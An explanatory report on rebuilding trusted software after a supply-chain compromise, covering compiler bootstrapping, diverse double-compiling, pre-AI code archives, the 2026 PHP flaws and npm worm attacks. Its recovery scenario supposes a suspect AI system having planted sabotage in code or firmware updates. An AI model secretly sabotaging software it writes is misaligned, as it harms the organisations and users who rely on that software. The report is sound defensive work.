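Starting with hex0, each program builds a slightly more capable one. The early programs, up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet, belong to a collection named stage0. Mes, which comes next, provides a C compiler written in the language Scheme. A separate project, live-bootstrap, follows much the same route and describes every step in *parts.rst* (Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues, 2024).

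| Stage | What it does | What it can build |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes | A fresh copy of itself, then hex1 |
| hex1 | Adds one-letter labels, so the programmer need not work out every jump by hand | hex2 |
| hex2 | Allows labels of any length | M0 |
| M0 | Lets programmers give instructions readable names | cc_x86 |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language | M2-Planet |
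| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C, for several types of processor | Better versions of the earlier tools, then Mes |
| Mes | Runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme | A modified version of TinyCC |
| TinyCC | Compiles nearly all standard C | Old versions of the standard Linux tools, and an old GCC |
| Old GCC | Compiles C, and later C++ | Newer versions of GCC |

GCC is the main compiler for Linux, and getting to a modern version takes several more steps. Live-bootstrap compiles version 4.0.4 with TinyCC, then uses it to reach 4.7.4, the last version written in C. That version can compile C++, so live-bootstrap can then build 10.4 and, after that, 13.1. Guix starts with an older GCC, 2.95.3, and works up to 4.9.4, from which it builds the rest of the system.

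These old versions have become necessary because newer software can no longer be built directly. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the library glibc has required Python since 2018. The Guix project complains that developers had solved many of these problems by the early 1990s but have since forgotten most of that practice.

The 357 bytes that Guix claims to start from don't include the ready-made copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, that it uses to run the first builds. This copy is about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times the size of hex0, and nobody can check it by hand. An altered copy could in principle tamper with everything it builds. Guix's developers want to remove the Guile binary and have been adapting Mes to take over part of its work.

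### Live-bootstrap's stricter rules

live-bootstrap tries to avoid this problem by starting with almost nothing else on the machine. Guix normally runs on an existing Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and starts every other program. A tainted kernel could hand the compiler different source code from what is on the disk. By default, live-bootstrap instead starts a tiny kernel written in hex0's notation. It uses that kernel to build TinyCC, then compiles a simple imitation of early Linux called Fiwix, and finally compiles Linux itself.

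Live-bootstrap is also stricter than Guix about what counts as source code. Many software releases include program-generated files that are too long and repetitive to read carefully. Live-bootstrap bans several kinds of these, along with compiled programs other than its seeds and any file that a build downloads before anyone can check it. According to the project, many Guix packages still use files that these rules forbid.

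These bans add a lot of work. Many build scripts need Perl, which ships with files that only Perl can generate. Live-bootstrap's developers therefore started with the oldest release of Perl 5, which had the fewest such files, and rewrote the two scripts they needed in another language. They then compiled six more versions, each with the one before, to reach a release that could build modern tools. Python took eight versions, from 2.0.1 to 3.11.1, and they had to build several of them twice.

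Live-bootstrap still needs another computer to collect the source code and write it to a disk in the right layout before the process can begin. The project calls this an unsolved problem. A compromised computer could change the files as it copies them. Early in the process, live-bootstrap builds a tool that checks the digital fingerprints of the source files, but the list of correct fingerprints comes from the same disk, so the computer could have changed that too. A recovery team could prepare the disk on two unrelated machines and compare the results.

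### How long it takes, and where the route stops

*parts.rst* gives no running time for the whole bootstrap, but it explains why much of it is slow. Until Linux starts, the machine can use only one processor core and a limited amount of memory. Many tools also have to be compiled more than once, because the first copy is too crude to build what comes later. live-bootstrap runs automatically once somebody has prepared the disk, so most of that time requires no human work.

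Guix's bootstrap took years to develop. The 2023 version was the third big reduction in its seed and came three years after the second. The wider effort had grown over six years from two people to around 100 in its chat channel. An organisation that discovered a compiler compromise tomorrow could use this work, but could not realistically repeat it during an emergency.

The finished route also doesn't cover every language. Live-bootstrap ends with working tools for C, C++, Perl, Python and Scheme. It includes no compiler for Java, Go, Rust or Haskell, so a team that relied on one of those would have to find or build another chain. Malka and colleagues point to Camlboot, which provides one for OCaml. If the hospital's booking program is in Java, its supplier needs a clean Java compiler as well as a clean GCC.

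When Guix announced its full-source bootstrap, it worked only on PC processors. RISC-V, a newer design, was a particular problem because GCC did not support it until after the switch to C++. The older versions that make the bootstrap possible could not produce programs for RISC-V, so volunteers had to add support to a version of GCC from before RISC-V chips were common.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

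A team that already has a modern compiler may prefer to test it with *diverse double-compiling* rather than replace it. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010).

Suppose a team suspects a compiler, *A*. The team has *S*, which is supposed to be the source code of *A*, and *P*, the source code of the older compiler that supposedly built it. The team also has an unrelated compiler, *T*, that it has reason to trust. It then does the following:

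1. Compile *P* with *T*, which gives a compiler, *X*.
2. Compile *S* with *X*, which gives a compiler, *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *c*(*s*, *k*) stands for the program that compiler *k* makes from source code *s*, the test is whether

*c*(*S*, *c*(*P*, *T*)) = *A*.

The test does not require different compilers to produce identical programs, and they usually don't. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different bytes, but both versions will print 4. Similarly, *X* will differ from the compiler that originally built *A*, because *T* built *X*. But both should be correct translations of *P*, so they should behave alike and produce the same bytes when they compile *S*. If *A* contains a backdoor that is missing from *S*, *Y* will lack it, and *Y* and *A* will not match.

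The test works only if *T* understands the version of the language in which *P* is written, and the compiler that *P* describes gives the same output every time it compiles the same input. The team also needs good reason to believe that *T*, the machine running the test and the program making the comparison contain nothing that would affect the result. Other faults are acceptable, so *T* can be slow, out of date or unsuitable for everyday work, provided it compiles *P* correctly. For an organisation with a cut-off date, an old compiler from before that date is a natural choice.

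A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a missing setting or a date stored in the program. Wheeler therefore recommends first repeating the original build with the original compiler. If that fails to reproduce *A*, the team has not identified everything that goes into the build. A successful repeat proves little by itself, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly.

A match shows only that *A* corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to check *S* and *P* for malicious code. This is a large job for a compiler such as GCC, but it is far easier than reading the compiled version, and the match makes it worth doing again.

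Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler. He had deliberately corrupted the Lisp compiler, and the test detected the corruption. Other developers later used the test on Mes. They compiled Mes on Guix, NixOS and Debian, with three different major versions of GCC, and got identical results each time. Wheeler considers this good evidence, but limited because the three systems share many components and all used some version of GCC. The developers later added TinyCC, which makes the check stronger because it is not a version of GCC.

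The NixOS experiment showed why shared components matter. If a team changes the compiler but uses the same altered build tool in both builds, both results will contain the backdoor and the comparison will pass. Malka and colleagues present this as a gap in diverse double-compiling. Wheeler's conditions exclude this case because they require a sound environment as well as a sound compiler, and he warns in his dissertation that attackers could hide malicious code in the tools around a compiler. But a team could easily overlook a minor tool it never suspected. It would be safer to run the second build on a system that shares no tools with the first.

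### Rebuilding everything else and comparing

Once a team has a clean compiler, it can move on to the thousands of other programs an organisation uses. It can use reproducible builds, as SolarWinds did with its parallel build environments, to check a published program against its source code without replacing the program.

Debian now checks far more of its packages than the eleven a developer spot-checked after the XZ Utils attack. Over the year to February 2026, developers introduced and expanded a service that monitors the official packages and tries to rebuild them (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The service uses a file that Debian saves with each build, which records the build conditions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that in May 2026 the service had reproduced more than 98% of packages on every type of processor, with 23,728 successes, which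 implies that fewer than 500 packages had failed.

Debian also no longer lets a package that nobody can reproduce move into the collection that will become its next stable release, due in mid-2027. Developers can request an exception, but they must explain why they cannot fix the problem. Debian (2026) accepts only programs compiled on its own build machines, so a developer with a compromised laptop cannot upload a finished program directly.

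With this in 2024, Canonical might not have needed to delete Ubuntu's packages before rebuilding them. It could have left them in place, rebuilt them on clean machines and replaced only those that differed from the new builds. The rebuild would have taken as much computing, but people using the unfinished release would have had far fewer broken programs.

Malka and two colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that NixOS's way of managing packages makes reproducible builds possible on a large scale. Yet the altered programs in the later experiment would have passed a reproducibility check, because anyone rebuilding NixOS from the same seed would get the same altered programs.

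Other software is much further behind. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,198 of the most widely used Java libraries and could trace only 191, about 16%, to a release process that outsiders could inspect. The true share may be higher, because GitHub deletes the relevant records after 90 days and had already done so for 471 libraries. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 44 of 100 Java packages would not build at all, even though their maintainers had taken at least one step towards reproducible builds. An organisation that found a compromise ten months late could probably rebuild most of its Linux system this way, but many of its Java programs would need individual attention.

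### What nobody has rebuilt

Even live-bootstrap relies on the machine it runs on. A computer's *firmware*, the software stored in its chips, runs first when the computer starts and loads everything else, so it can interfere with hex0. The processor also contains microcode, a layer of instructions that controls how it carries out a program. Thompson warned in 1984 that a well-hidden fault in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

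Diverse double-compiling could in theory apply to hardware, but engineers have no easy way to check whether two chips are equal. Wheeler describes a sabotaged processor called A2, which University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016. The alteration could be as small as one gate, the basic switching unit of a chip, and a single factory employee could add it. Contracts also often bar chip designers from seeing the details of parts they buy from other companies, so they may not know what the finished chip should contain. In 2019 researchers showed an X-ray technique that might eventually let designers compare a whole chip with its plans without destroying it.

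A recovery team can run the same bootstrap on computers of different ages and from different manufacturers. If the results match, a hardware backdoor would have to be present in every machine and act the same way in each to have corrupted them. For a compromise that began with AI-written software, computers bought and last updated before the cut-off date are a reasonable root of trust. The main worry is firmware updates, since a suspect AI system may have written them and wiping the disk does not remove them.

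The source code could also contain a flaw in plain sight. Wheeler's dissertation describes a 2003 attempt to add a backdoor to Linux with two lines of code that looked like an ordinary check but used one equals sign where two belonged. Developers caught the change quickly because their tools flagged a mismatch between copies of the code. InterBase, a commercial database, had a secret account with a fixed password in every version from 1994 to 2001. Outside developers found it within six months after the company published the source code. Publishing source code evidently helps people find such flaws, but six months is a long time for a recovery team to wait. Both flaws were also short and fairly simple.

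Any such sabotage in the source code would survive a bootstrap, as it would Canonical's rebuild, because it would be compiled back in. But a bootstrap can remove doubt about the compiler, leaving a team with only the source code to check.

The bootstrap is more useful for this purpose because it uses old software. The tools live-bootstrap compiles include a file-comparison program from 1994 and a text-processing program from 1999, long before any language model could have written them. A team could check the older files against a source code archive from before the cut-off date, if it had one. The project's own scripts and patches date from 2021 onwards and would need a closer look.

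## Software Heritage and the Arctic Code Vault: source code from before AI

A recovery team with a clean compiler still needs source code from before the team's cut-off date. Two public archives keep such code. Software Heritage, a non-profit project started at Inria, the French computing research institute, collects all the public source code it can find. GitHub, the largest site where programmers share code, copied its active public projects in February 2020 and stored the copy on film in an Arctic mine.

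Either archive could give a team code that no recent AI system has written or changed. But old code lacks every security fix made since, and many recent fixes repair flaws that AI tools found.

### How Software Heritage collects code

Software Heritage (2026) reported that its archive held 28 billion source files by March 2026. In an activity report published that January, Software Heritage (2026) counted 421 million projects, about 77 million more than its *Annual Report* had listed for 2024. Because so much of the archive arrived recently, a team could not treat all of it as pre-AI and would have to select older versions by date.

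Zacchiroli (2026), a co-founder of the archive, describes how it collects code. Programs called listers get lists of projects from hosting sites such as GitHub and from software collections such as Debian's. Other programs, called loaders, download each project, convert it to a common format and skip files the archive already holds. Libraries also deposit code directly. Software Heritage noted in a November 2025 talk that the archive still has code from some sites that no longer exist.

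### Checking that a file is unchanged

Every file in the archive has an identifier that anyone can calculate from its contents. A *hash function* turns the file's bytes into a short number of fixed length, and changing a single byte gives an entirely different number. The archive calculates a folder's identifier from the names and identifiers of everything inside it. For a saved version of a project, it uses the identifiers of the top folder and the previous version, along with the author, date and description. Anyone with that version's identifier, which fits on one line, can therefore use it to check a copy of the whole project and its history.

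Suppose that in August the hospital's supplier had written down the identifier of a public library that the booking program uses. The supplier could now download that library from anywhere, even a server it distrusted, then recalculate the identifier on a clean laptop and check that it matches. An early description of the project, quoted in the online discussion *Software Heritage Archive*, notes that people can verify code this way without relying on the archive.

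Software Heritage's identifiers currently rely on the hash function SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an attacker who prepared both files could later swap one for the other. To tamper with most archived code, an attacker would have to make a new file that matches one somebody else wrote, and there is no known way to do that.

An identifier shows that a file is unchanged but not how old it is. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, accepts whatever date the developer's computer supplies. Somebody could add a tainted change today and date it 2019. Software Heritage records when it visited each site and what it found there. A recovery team should rely on the visit dates, which makes the archive's visit records part of the team's root of trust.

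Other institutions keep mirrors, which are full copies of the archive on their own computers. If an intruder altered old records in the main archive, a team could compare them with a mirror's copies. Mirrors protect new records less well because they copy them from the main archive and could copy false entries too, much as the same malware infected all of Maersk's connected directories.

Guix already uses Software Heritage as a fallback. Each Guix package recipe gives an address for the source code and a fingerprint of the expected contents. If the address stops working, Guix looks for the same code in Software Heritage and rejects anything with a different fingerprint. Many projects publish their source as a compressed bundle, but Software Heritage keeps only the files inside, so Guix uses a companion tool, Disarchive, to reassemble the bundle exactly. Software Heritage also collects code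 that Nix's recipes refer to, but Nix depends mainly on its own store of downloaded source.

### 21 terabytes on film

GitHub took its snapshot on 2 February 2020. According to TechRadar, it included every public project changed since 13 November 2019, and every project with at least one star (a user's bookmark) and a change in the year before the snapshot. It also included every project with at least 250 stars, regardless of when it was last changed.

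The snapshot contains only the latest state of each project's main version, without its history. GitHub says it also left out compiled programs and other non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes, except in projects with 250 stars or more.

Piql, a Norwegian company, wrote the 21 terabytes to 186 reels of light-sensitive film, which GitHub (2020) says should last a thousand years. The reels went to a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic, in July 2020. Two years later GitHub put them in a steel vault inside the mine (GitHub, *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, 2022). By then there were 188 reels, and the collection included readable works explaining how computers and software function.

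Each reel has 65,000 frames, or about 12 million across the original 186. Most frames are QR codes containing compressed data. To read a project back, a team would have to fetch the right reel, photograph its frames, decode the QR codes, decompress the data and unpack the project's files. GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) describes a guide laid out like a printed page that explains these steps, and an index that gives each project's location, so the team would need only a few of the reels.

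An organisation in a hurry would do better to start with Software Heritage, which can supply much of the same code over the internet. In a recovery, the vault would mainly be useful for checking the online copies, because nobody can alter a reel of film through a network. A team could calculate the identifiers of files on the film and compare them with Software Heritage's. Where GitHub left out large files, the folder identifiers would differ, but the identifiers of the remaining files should still match.

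### Code as pre-war steel

Nuclear weapons tests from 1945 onwards put radioactive particles into the air. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, so steel made since then picked up traces of radioactivity. People building sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, including steel from sunken warships.

Rajiv Pant's *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, then technology chief at the internet company Cloudflare, with comparing writing from before ChatGPT to pre-nuclear steel. A column in Lab News' *Lab Babble* describes digital content from before 2022 as "the unpolluted low background material that we will need to rebuild everything". These writers were worried about AI-generated text crowding out reliable knowledge, not about sabotage.

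The comparison works for code in one respect, since the date alone rules out one source of contamination. GitHub released the first preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021, more than a year after the snapshot. The snapshot also predates the known activity of the person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor. The date does not rule out sabotage by earlier human programmers, such as the secret account in the InterBase database.

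Steel is easier to check than code, though, because a laboratory can measure how radioactive a piece of steel is, whatever its owner claims about its age. No such test exists for code, so archived code is only as trustworthy as the evidence for its date.

Most recoveries would not need code from 2020. The hospital's cut-off date is 1 September, so it could use whatever Software Heritage had collected by late August and lose only months of other people's work. The Arctic snapshot would be useful if an organisation distrusted AI-written code in general, or discovered a compromise that had begun years earlier.

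### Whether old source still builds

Researchers have tested how well old code survives by rebuilding past versions of nixpkgs, the collection of build recipes behind NixOS. Nixpkgs suits this test because each revision specifies the exact version of everything a build needs. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024) began with the oldest revision in its dataset, from 2017. That revision had 14,753 build jobs for ordinary PC processors, and 14,461 of them had succeeded at the time.

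In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka and two colleagues rebuilt the same revision and 16 others, spread evenly up to 2023. Between 99.68% and 99.95% of the packages in each revision still built. These figures count every build that finished, whether or not its output was identical to the original.

These figures are encouraging, but the 2017 rebuild relied on Nix's cache, which a recovery team might have to do without. The researchers took the source code from the cache, so they did not test whether the original download addresses still worked. They also built each package separately, using ready-made copies of the other packages it needed. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it did not show whether anyone could rebuild an entire past revision without the cache. A team that trusted a 2017 cache could do as well as the researchers, but one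 that suspected the cached programs would have to start with much less, perhaps something like Guix's 357 bytes.

Results are worse for phone apps. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tried to build 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, using a system adapted for older software. Each version had once been rebuilt bit for bit, and 15,831 (83.7%) could be built again. The others failed because the tools and services their builds depended on had changed.

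The F-Droid sample probably gives too favorable a picture of old software, since its developers had taken unusual care. The Java packages in the study that Hassanshahi and colleagues cite did much worse. The difference seems to come mostly from whether anyone saved the exact tools and libraries along with the source code.

### What the archives leave out

Neither archive would have the hospital's booking program, because the supplier never published it. The same is true of most software that companies write for themselves or sell without the source code. The archives also lack an organisation's settings, staff access lists, signing keys and records, all of which it would need to get a rebuilt program working.

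Public code can also be incomplete, since a project's files may include instructions for an online build service but not the machines and secret settings that the service used. Neither archive was designed for trained models, whose weights are often far larger than a program's source.

Replacing missing dependencies could introduce compromised code. A program's source often specifies a library as "version 2 or later", and an installer run today will usually choose the newest version that fits. A team could compile a program from 2020 on a clean machine and end up with tainted libraries from last month. To prevent this, the team has to specify the old version of every library the program uses, directly or indirectly, and obtain copies that date from before the cut-off.

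### PHP's emergency fixes of October 2026

Restoring old source code also restores its old flaws, as it would with the hospital's August program. For example, on 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Details had leaked the day before, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline before the fixes were ready.

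OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every PHP version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11 as affected by the flaws. A team that restored PHP from a 2020 archive would bring both back.

A developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem that outside auditors had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. The security team tried several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the work repeatedly stalled.

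The flaw had seemed theoretical for two years, but it became urgent within a day in August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to run code through it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz, also using AI models, followed on 24 August. Calif wrote in its published account that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

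By late October attackers had exploited the flaws, but not on a large scale, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted. The limited damage doesn't show that an old version is safe to run, since many organisations had patched or disconnected their servers and attackers have had the details of the flaws ever since.

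*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one left by an incomplete fix in October. Earlier in the year, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) described another flaw that researchers found with AI help. An organisation returning to old PHP code would need a steady supply of fixes.

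But an organisation that distrusts AI-handled code may also distrust the fixes. The PHP Foundation says that AI helps its security team to check and sort reports, while "a person makes every call and works on every patch". That does not rule out a model having suggested some of the code. Geniar (2026) wrote most of the installation instructions in *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and suggested that readers have their own AI tools carry them out. He had tested every command, but an administrator who followed that suggestion would have let an AI system change a live server.

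### Using old code without its old flaws

Going back to an archived version means accepting known flaws to avoid hidden ones that may not exist. Anyone who reads a security notice can try to exploit a known flaw, whereas a hidden backdoor is mainly useful to whoever planted it. For a public website, the known flaws are usually the greater danger. A backdoor may be the greater danger for a computer that signs software and never connects to the internet, because outsiders cannot reach its old flaws but a backdoor could corrupt everything it signs.

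An organisation can *isolate* the old version so that attackers cannot easily reach it. Hosting companies did this briefly in October. Upsun's *Critical PHP security patches* describes filtering traffic to protect apps on PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 until their fixes were ready. A filter can only block attacks it recognises, and it is also recently updated software. The hospital could isolate an internal records system by limiting it to a few computers on a separate network, but not a booking site that has to accept requests from any patient's phone.

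A hospital's supplier could instead have its programmers *rewrite each fix by hand* from the description of the flaw, without copying the published patch. This keeps out all the suspect code. Fixing a simple flaw, such as a missing check on a form, might take an afternoon. But the PHP flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses, and PHP's specialists had struggled for months to choose a fix. The supplier's programmers would probably do worse, and no other users would be running their version and reporting faults.

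The remaining choice is to *accept selected patches after reviewing them*. PHP's developers made this easier by publishing fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which they no longer officially supported, according to OpenNET's *Раскрыты детали уязвимостей в PHP и опубликованы корректирующие обновления* (2026). CloudLinux's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026) lists fixed packages that the company released the same day for versions as old as 5.2.

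PHP 7.4 is a promising starting point because its last official release, 7.4.33, came out in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. A team could get that source from Software Heritage, confirm when the archive had collected it, and add only the later fixes it needed. The team would then need to examine a short list of changes instead of four years of development. It might have to adapt its own program, since software written for PHP 8 may not run on 7.4.

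Ready-made fixes for old versions are less certain to be available than it seemed in October. *PHP Releases Critical Security Patches* (Gonzales, 2026) describes November updates for versions 8.2 to 8.5. A team using 7.4 would have to find a company that had adapted them or adapt them itself, and then review the adaptation as well.

Reviewers should check that every changed line is necessary for the fix, and ask for an explanation of any that isn't. They can also run a test that triggers the flaw before the patch is applied but not after. This confirms that the patch fixes the flaw, but the patch could still add something harmful. A short patch is easier to read than a whole program, though the 2003 attempt to put a backdoor in Linux needed only two lines.

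Reviewed patches are probably the safest of these choices for the booking site, because it has to be online for patients and is therefore exposed to attackers. The supplier could be stricter with the machine that compiles the site, running older software on it without the new patches, as long as it kept the machine off the network and brought in source code on a disk.

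## The npm worms: what provenance records can and cannot show

A team that accepts some recent patches and rejects others has to know where each one came from, which provenance records are supposed to show. Attackers have repeatedly targeted npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, since September 2025, and in several of the 2026 attacks the malicious packages had valid provenance records.

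### From Shai-Hulud to the 2026 waves

The attackers used *worms*, programs that spread by themselves. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole their passwords and access keys, then used them to publish infected versions of packages the developer maintained.

GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the first worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number at over 500, and GitHub says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500. The higher figures may count versions rather than packages, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* lists 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. In November, a second worm hit 796 packages with more than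 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog figures cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

After the September attack, npm blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. CISA told users to search any stored copies of downloaded packages and their *lockfiles*, which list the exact version of every package a project uses. It also told them to replace all developer credentials immediately, because deleting an infected package does not stop a thief from using stolen credentials. CISA recommended using "known safe" releases from before 16 September. The date alone would not have been enough, because GitHub had heard about the worm two days earlier.

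On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026). VentureBeat reports that within 48 hours the campaign had grown to 172 packages and 403 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, the registry for Python.

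Outside researchers noticed the compromised TanStack packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack marked the bad versions as unsafe and worked with npm to remove them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) adds that TanStack's own monitoring missed the attack, which could have gone unnoticed much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

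Because the detection delay was so short, the advisory could give an unusually precise cut-off, telling users to return to versions from before 19:00 UTC that day. For most of the packages, the last good version dated from 15 March, so users lost no legitimate updates by going back. Cleaning their machines took more work, because anyone who had installed a bad version had to treat the computer as compromised and replace every credential the installation could have reached. According to VentureBeat, the security company Wiz found that the worm would wipe a user's files if they cancelled the stolen credentials before isolating the machine.

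More waves followed. On 1 June, attackers published 96 malicious versions in the software company Red Hat's part of npm, according to AlgeriaTech News. In late August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described an infected package whose worm could also spread through PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. In both cases, the malicious releases had valid provenance.

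### From a commit to an installed file

An npm provenance record is an *in-toto statement*, which identifies an artefact by its digital fingerprint and makes claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that recommends this format and defines what the claims should cover. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), which proposes curated collections of vetted modules, the claims include the builder's identity, the build instructions, the settings of the build environment and the fingerprints of the dependencies. The *Sigstore* service provides the certificate for signing the statement.

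Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, describes how these records work on npm and gives undici, a library for making web requests, as an example. A release of undici goes through these steps:

1. A developer saves a change to the source code as a *commit*.
2. GitHub's build service follows the instructions in a file named release.yml and packs the result into an archive.
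3. GitHub gives the build job a temporary identity token. Sigstore accepts the token and issues a short-lived certificate that names undici's repository, the instruction file and the branch of the code.
4. The job uses the certificate to sign a statement linking the archive's fingerprint to the source and the build.
5. npm publishes the archive and the statement.
6. A user's installer downloads the archive and compares its fingerprint with the one in the lockfile. The user can also check the signature and confirm that the archive came from undici's repository.

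Because the certificate expires quickly, the project has no permanent signing key for an intruder to steal. But the record covers only the archive, and some packages run a script during installation that can fetch or change other files. The TanStack malware ran through such a script.

SLSA also grades builds. Build Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep each build from influencing other builds or reaching the signing credentials.

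A *software bill of materials* lists the components inside a finished program and their versions. If the hospital had one for every program it runs, it could quickly find the programs that contain an infected library. But these lists usually leave out the tools that built the program. After the XZ Utils attack, Ubuntu's developers could not have used a list of each package's contents to work out which packages to rebuild, because the backdoor had been on the build machines.

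Many packages have no provenance record. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These figures probably overstate coverage across npm, because the sample included only packages with regular releases.

### Why the malicious releases had valid records

In September 2025, GitHub had urged projects to adopt *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts releases from a recognised build job instead of relying on a maintainer's password or stored key. TanStack had done this, but the attackers got their own code to run inside its release job, took the job's temporary identity token, and used it to publish directly to npm.

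SLSA (2026) explains that the resulting records correctly named TanStack's repository, release instructions and branch, because the job had run there. The records could not show that a stranger's code had been running in the same job. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the TanStack packages the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. According to The CyberSec Guru, the August release also had valid records because the attacker published it through the project's own trusted identity.

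Several news reports put the TanStack builds at Level 3, but the SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attackers had planted altered files in a store shared between jobs, which Level 3 forbids. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the distinction is real. A build service with proper isolation would have blocked this route, though it would not have helped if the malicious code had been in the project's source, as at XZ Utils.

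Comparing builds, as SolarWinds now does, would have exposed the TanStack attack, because the project's source code was clean. A simpler warning sign was that new packages had appeared on npm even though both release jobs had failed.

npm now offers *staged publishing*, which holds a release until a person approves it. getcommit.dev argues that this closes the gap. It would probably have stopped the TanStack releases, since the maintainers had not asked for them. It offers less protection when an attacker alters a release that the maintainers are expecting, unless somebody examines the finished package before approving it.

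### Refusing a release with a weaker record

A missing provenance record can be a warning sign. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of axios, another library for web requests. Earlier versions had come through trusted publishing, but the malicious ones had no provenance record. An optional setting in pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, refuses any release with a weaker record than an earlier release of the same package.

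Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen maintainer credentials. The rule would have blocked 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including both versions of axios. The rest belonged to packages that had never had provenance, so there was nothing to compare them with. The rule also cannot stop attackers who publish through a project's own trusted system. By late September 2026, attackers had released 119 malicious versions of 46 packages this way.

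The rule also blocks some legitimate software. It prevented installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, and one release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix for an older version, and a maintainer had published it by hand. pnpm could not distinguish the fix from an attack using the records alone.

Waiting before installing new releases would have worked better against these attacks. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. But a delay helps only if someone else discovers the problem in time, and the XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about a month. A delay also holds back urgent fixes, such as PHP's in October 2026, so a team would need a way to make exceptions.

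### Marks on AI-written code

A provenance record can show which commit a package was built from, but not whether an AI model wrote that commit. Most public evidence of AI authorship comes from *commit trailers*, lines of text at the end of the message that describes a change. Anthropic's Claude Code normally adds a trailer naming Claude as co-author, along with a model identifier. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits with this trailer from 13 months of public GitHub activity.

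Where a mark exists, it is usually right. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 marked commits by hand and found no errors, although such a check might miss a forgery. A trailer is ordinary text, so anyone can add or delete one.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some tools list themselves as co-author, some as author, and others may leave no sign. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code users can replace its mark with any text and Cursor users can turn theirs off. In *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), more than a quarter of 4,738 projects with settings for AI coding tools had no marked AI commits. Some of those projects may have set up a tool and hardly used it, but others probably contain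 unmarked AI work.

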